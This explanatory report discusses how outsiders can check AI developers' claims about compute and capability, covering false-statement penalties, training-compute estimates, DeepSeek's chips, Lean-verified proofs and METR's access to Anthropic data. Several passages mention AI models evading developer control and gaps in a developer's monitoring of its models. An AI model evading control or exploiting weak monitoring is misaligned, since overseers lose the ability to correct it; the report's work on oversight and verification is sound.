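The signals that are easiest to change will probably become unreliable first, since a company can rewrite its careers page in an afternoon. Copies archived before anyone was paying attention remain useful. Developers who know that analysts watch construction sites are more likely to hide their activity than to build decoys. The scrutiny gives them another reason, for example, to rent from a cloud company or put equipment indoors. Nobody has shown that a leading AI developer has done either to avoid analysts, and there are plenty of commercial reasons to do both.

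### Penalties for false statements

Legal penalties make some false statements riskier for a developer. Investors can sue over an important misstatement in a registration document, such as Anthropic's or SpaceX's, even if the error was honest. For most other statements to investors, they have to show that the company lied or was reckless. That rule also protects people who buy shares in private companies, so it covers what OpenAI tells its investors.

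Regulators have already punished companies for exaggerating about AI. In March 2024 the SEC announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. Neither firm developed advanced models, and the fines were small.

Under the federal Clean Air Act, knowingly making an important false statement in a permit application can bring up to two years in prison, which is a good reason to trust the list of generators in an application. But observers have no such list when a company never applies, as with xAI's temporary turbines in Mississippi.

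California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025 and in force since January 1, 2026, specifically covers statements about AI risk. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own published safety framework. Neither rule applies to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

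The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. An analysis for the California Assembly lists some of these causes, such as a model that evades its developer's control or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A false claim about the number of chips at a site would normally fall outside the law, but a false claim about the number of safety staff might fall within it if the company used that number to show how well it was managing catastrophic risks.

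The penalties are also modest. California (2025) sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, covers only large developers, and allows only the state's attorney general to sue. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Being caught in a lie would probably hurt a company's reputation more than its finances.

A ban on false statements can also encourage companies to say less, particularly in interviews, where lawyers can't check every sentence. California limits this effect by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. Developers may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must keep the original for five years and, where possible, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Readers will therefore usually know when something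 is missing.

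## Can these traces show what a model is able to do?

If a developer hid nothing and every permit, filing and job advertisement was accurate, outsiders could estimate its compute fairly well. To work out what its models can do, they would also have to estimate how much of that compute went into training one model, and then how good a model that much training produces. Outsiders can roughly estimate the training compute, but they have very little evidence for estimating the model's quality.

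### From a building to a training run

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

operations = H100-equivalents × peak speed of one H100 × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

A building with 100 megawatts of IT power can hold recent Nvidia chips equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. An H100 can perform up to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. If the chips average 40% of their peak speed, they perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. In 16-bit arithmetic, where an H100 is half as fast, the total would be about 3.7 × 10²⁶.

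The assumed 40% could easily be too high. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, uses 30% for a large run on Huawei chips and assumes that, because of failures and restarts, the chips make progress only 40 to 75% of the time. Together these reduce the useful share to 12 to 23% of peak. Nvidia's systems probably lose less, but few developers publish the figure.

The developer is also unlikely to use the whole building for one run, since it may be serving customers, running experiments or renting out part of the space. The table shows the total for different shares of the site used by a single run and compares it with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report.

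| Share of the site | Operations in 90 days | Above the 2023 reporting level? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 50% | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 20% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 10% | 7.4 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | No |

Even a developer that devotes a site to one model uses much of the compute for work other than the final training run, such as testing designs, training smaller versions and refining the result. Cunningham suggests that the final run may take a fifth or less of the total.

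The errors in these steps multiply. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Suppose an outsider can guess the length of the run and the share of peak speed to within a factor of 1.5 each, and the share of the site to within a factor of 3, also about 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, combining their logarithms as a root sum of squares gives an overall factor of about 3.6. With a guess of a fifth of the site, the estimate would range from about 4 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

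Measuring the building's power perfectly would reduce that factor only from 3.6 to about 3.5, while learning what share of the site the developer used would reduce it to 1.9. An honest disclosure about who uses the chips would therefore improve this estimate much more than better satellite images would.

### Why the same compute can produce different models

If a developer describes its model in enough detail, outsiders can estimate the size of the training run without knowing anything about the building:

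operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text a model trains on, and active parameters are the ones it uses for each token. Many recent models have a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the network at a time. LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of about 48 billion per token. Meituan reports training it on more than 35 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham calculates that using every parameter for every token would have taken 33 times as many operations.

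Design choices like this make compute a poor guide to ability. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain, and Western commentators have described it as a frontier-class model. The 100-megawatt building in the example could complete about 30 such runs in 90 days, so anyone who judged by compute alone would expect its owner to be far ahead of Moonshot. The estimate for K3 is shaky, because Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used and Cunningham assumed the same amount as LongCat, 35 trillion tokens. But even if the true figure for compute were three times as high, the building could complete about ten runs in that time.

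A developer can also improve a model after pretraining by training it further on particular kinds of task. In July 2026, DeepSeek released an update to V4-Flash, the smaller of its two V4 models. According to DeepSeek, the updated model substantially outperformed the April preview of the larger model, V4-Pro, on several tests of coding and agent tasks. V4-Flash's design and size hadn't changed since April, and the gains came from the further training. Nobody could have predicted them by watching DeepSeek's data centers.

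If an outsider can judge the efficiency of a developer's methods only to within a factor of 3, including that error raises the overall uncertainty from a factor of 3.6 to about 5.4. The top of the range would then be almost 30 times the bottom. The estimate would still be of efficiency-adjusted compute, and nobody has a reliable formula for predicting from that whether a model can, for example, do a researcher's job.

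Compute estimates work better for rejecting claims about training than claims about capability. A company whose chips can perform only 10²⁴ operations a year cannot have used them to train a model with 10²⁶ operations that year. It might still have a very capable model, because it could have rented chips elsewhere or trained on answers from a competitor's model.

### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips

In December 2024 DeepSeek released its V3 model and reported that the final training run had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million. (The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market.) The company calculated the cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure in its technical report excluded earlier research, experiments with designs and data, salaries, and the price of buying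 the chips. Many commentators nevertheless treated $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model.

DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another. Its 2.788 million chip-hours, spread over 2,048 chips, come to about 57 days. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek says it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To do that in the reported chip-hours, the H800s would have run at 17% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, or 33% of their 16-bit peak, which is believable. Anyone can verify the number of parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but outsiders have to take the company's word for the tokens and the hours. If DeepSeek had really used ten times as many chip-hours, its chips would have run at less than 2% of their 8-bit peak, unless it had also understated how much text it used.

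SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including H800s, H100s and slower H20s. This is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it trained on 2,048 chips, which would be about 4% of that fleet. The rest could have been running experiments or serving users. At DeepSeek's own price of $2 per chip-hour, 50,000 chips would cost about $876 million a year, though H20s should be cheaper. The estimate is useful evidence that DeepSeek had far more chips than the training run used, but weaker evidence of the exact number, because outsiders can't repeat it.

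In a September 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of training its reasoning model R1, which it built on V3, at $294,000. That figure again covered particular runs and left out the cost of V3 itself.

The most revealing later evidence was a leaked transcript, which began circulating in July 2026, of a private session in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours. Liang reportedly told them that DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek then paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated about the leak. This suggests that the transcript is broadly genuine, though some of its numbers may still be wrong. Liang had a reason to impress investors, but he would have risked losing them if they later found that the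 numbers were false.

Cunningham checked the claim against what is known about the hardware. Four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip is a reasonable ratio for running finished models, but for training the ratio is more like eight or ten to one. The 16,000 chips would therefore match only about 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia GB300s in training.

The chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers. Cunningham estimates that those customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting the free chatbot. The chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to V4-Flash, but only about 3 to 5 trillion if they all went to V4-Pro.

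The transcript doesn't show whether DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Huawei chips. Reuters reported that Huawei chips had done some of V4's training, but this could have been the lighter work after pretraining. Having only 16,000 chips doesn't rule out pretraining. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could pretrain a model like K3 in about 49 days, so 16,000 would need about 150 days if they did nothing else. The 16,000 figure also doesn't help check SemiAnalysis's estimate, which was for Nvidia chips.

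DeepSeek had published V3, so people could download the model and test what it could do without any of these estimates.

### Results that anyone can check

Sometimes a developer's staff publish work that a model helped produce, and outsiders can check it directly. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

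The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, so a bug in one of them would not have been enough to let an error through. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no one had added the conclusion as an assumption.

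The checks show whether the proof is correct, but not how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge could have supplied every important idea and left Claude to fill in the details, or Claude could have produced the same 17 million lines with hardly any guidance. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, but he is also giving up some of the credit, which makes the remark more believable. A full record of their sessions would be better evidence. It would also help to know how many other hard problems Claude had tried and failed to solve.

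The same question caused a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a prize problem about them and published it in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem. Their work built on a program Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it.

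Lean can confirm that OpenAI's proof is correct, but it cannot show where the proof's central idea came from. If OpenAI's agents found the approach on their own, the result is evidence of much greater ability than if someone had told them which approach was promising. Dated messages and records of the agents' work might show which happened, but outsiders can't see most of them.

### When the evidence is inside the company

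Outsiders can check some claims only if the developer gives them access. Anthropic argued in an August 2026 report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Three METR researchers read an internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

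The internal version contained examples, which Anthropic had left out of the public one, that led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No satellite image or job advertisement could have corrected the overly favorable view that someone would have formed from the public report alone. The reviewers' access was also limited, because they relied entirely on Anthropic's report. The company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

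METR had far better access for its later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

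A public summary can leave out a lot. The public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was consistent with these numbers, but most readers would probably have imagined something well below two.

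In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private data, METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers who can't examine the evidence have to decide how far to trust METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work on acceleration, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted parts. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms make METR's conclusions much better evidence than Anthropic's word alone.

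Even direct testing may not show how capable a model is. In June 2026, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. It still had enough evidence to judge that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

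Outsiders know even less about models that a developer keeps to itself. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its most capable model on July 15 was "Model 2", which it used only internally and considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The public could not test the model, and no customers could post its answers online. A remarkable result can reveal that such a model exists, but only if the developer publishes the result and attributes it to the model.

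### Adding up several signals

Observers usually have more than one piece of evidence. Multiplying the likelihood ratios together gives the right answer only if the pieces are independent, meaning that seeing one piece doesn't make another more or less likely, either among cases where the claim is true or among cases where it is false.

Suppose a developer issues a press release saying it has trained a model on 200,000 chips. If there is a 90% chance it would do this when the claim is true and a 30% chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 3. Two news sites then copy the press release, as they would have done whether or not it was true. Their reports add no further evidence, so an observer who started at even odds should now be at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. An observer who mistook the two reports for independent evidence, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the ratios and arrive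 at 9 to 1, or 90%.

When two pieces of evidence, A and B, may be related, B should count only for what it adds to A:

combined ratio = ratio for A × (probability of B given A if the claim is true ÷ probability of B given A if it is false)

If one of the news sites had called the local utility first, it might have had an 80% chance of publishing the story if the claim were true and a 40% chance if it were false. Its report would then double the odds to 6 to 1. Two analysts can similarly share an error, for example if they count coolers in different images but use the same wrong figure for the power each chip needs.

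Cooling units, a power contract and a supplier's accounts can all be independent evidence that a developer has a lot of compute. But they indicate what its models can do almost entirely by showing how much compute it has. An observer who is already confident about the compute would learn very little about ability from another sign of it, but could learn a great deal from a single test of the model.

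### Open-source information in verification proposals

Researchers who study how countries could check one another's compliance with AI agreements give public traces a minor role. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six main methods:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that record measurements such as power use
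- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

They list satellite images and open-source information only as "less robust" supplements, probably because an inspector would need to know which models, data and code a developer had used, even if a government was determined to hide them. Satellite images can help find an undeclared data center, but they can't show what a declared one is computing.

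Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips from the factory onward, even for finding hidden compute. Only a few companies make the chips, so inspectors could monitor the supply chain. Secret data centers may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips.

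Such a site could be small. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which need about 2.5 megawatts of IT power at 700 watts per chip plus the usual allowance for the rest of the servers. That is a fortieth as much as the building in the example above needs. An analyst looking for large cooling systems would probably miss a site that size.

The main advantage of public traces is that people can use them now, without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues expect that, until much more research is done, governments could get around the methods based on chips and attached devices. Whistleblower programs and interviews need much less preparation, but a government or company has to set them up and protect the people who talk.

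Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, reached a similar view about a different problem, how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They consider open-source methods "complementary, not primary", because many of the most informative records, such as a company's internal logs, are private. They rate purchasing records and regulatory filings as easy to collect but only moderately valuable. They give conversations with AI systems that users post online the top rating for both ease of collection and value. Those conversations show what a model did, but they exist only for models that people outside the company can use. Bollinger and colleagues also think public evidence could help persuade regulators to demand access to the private records.
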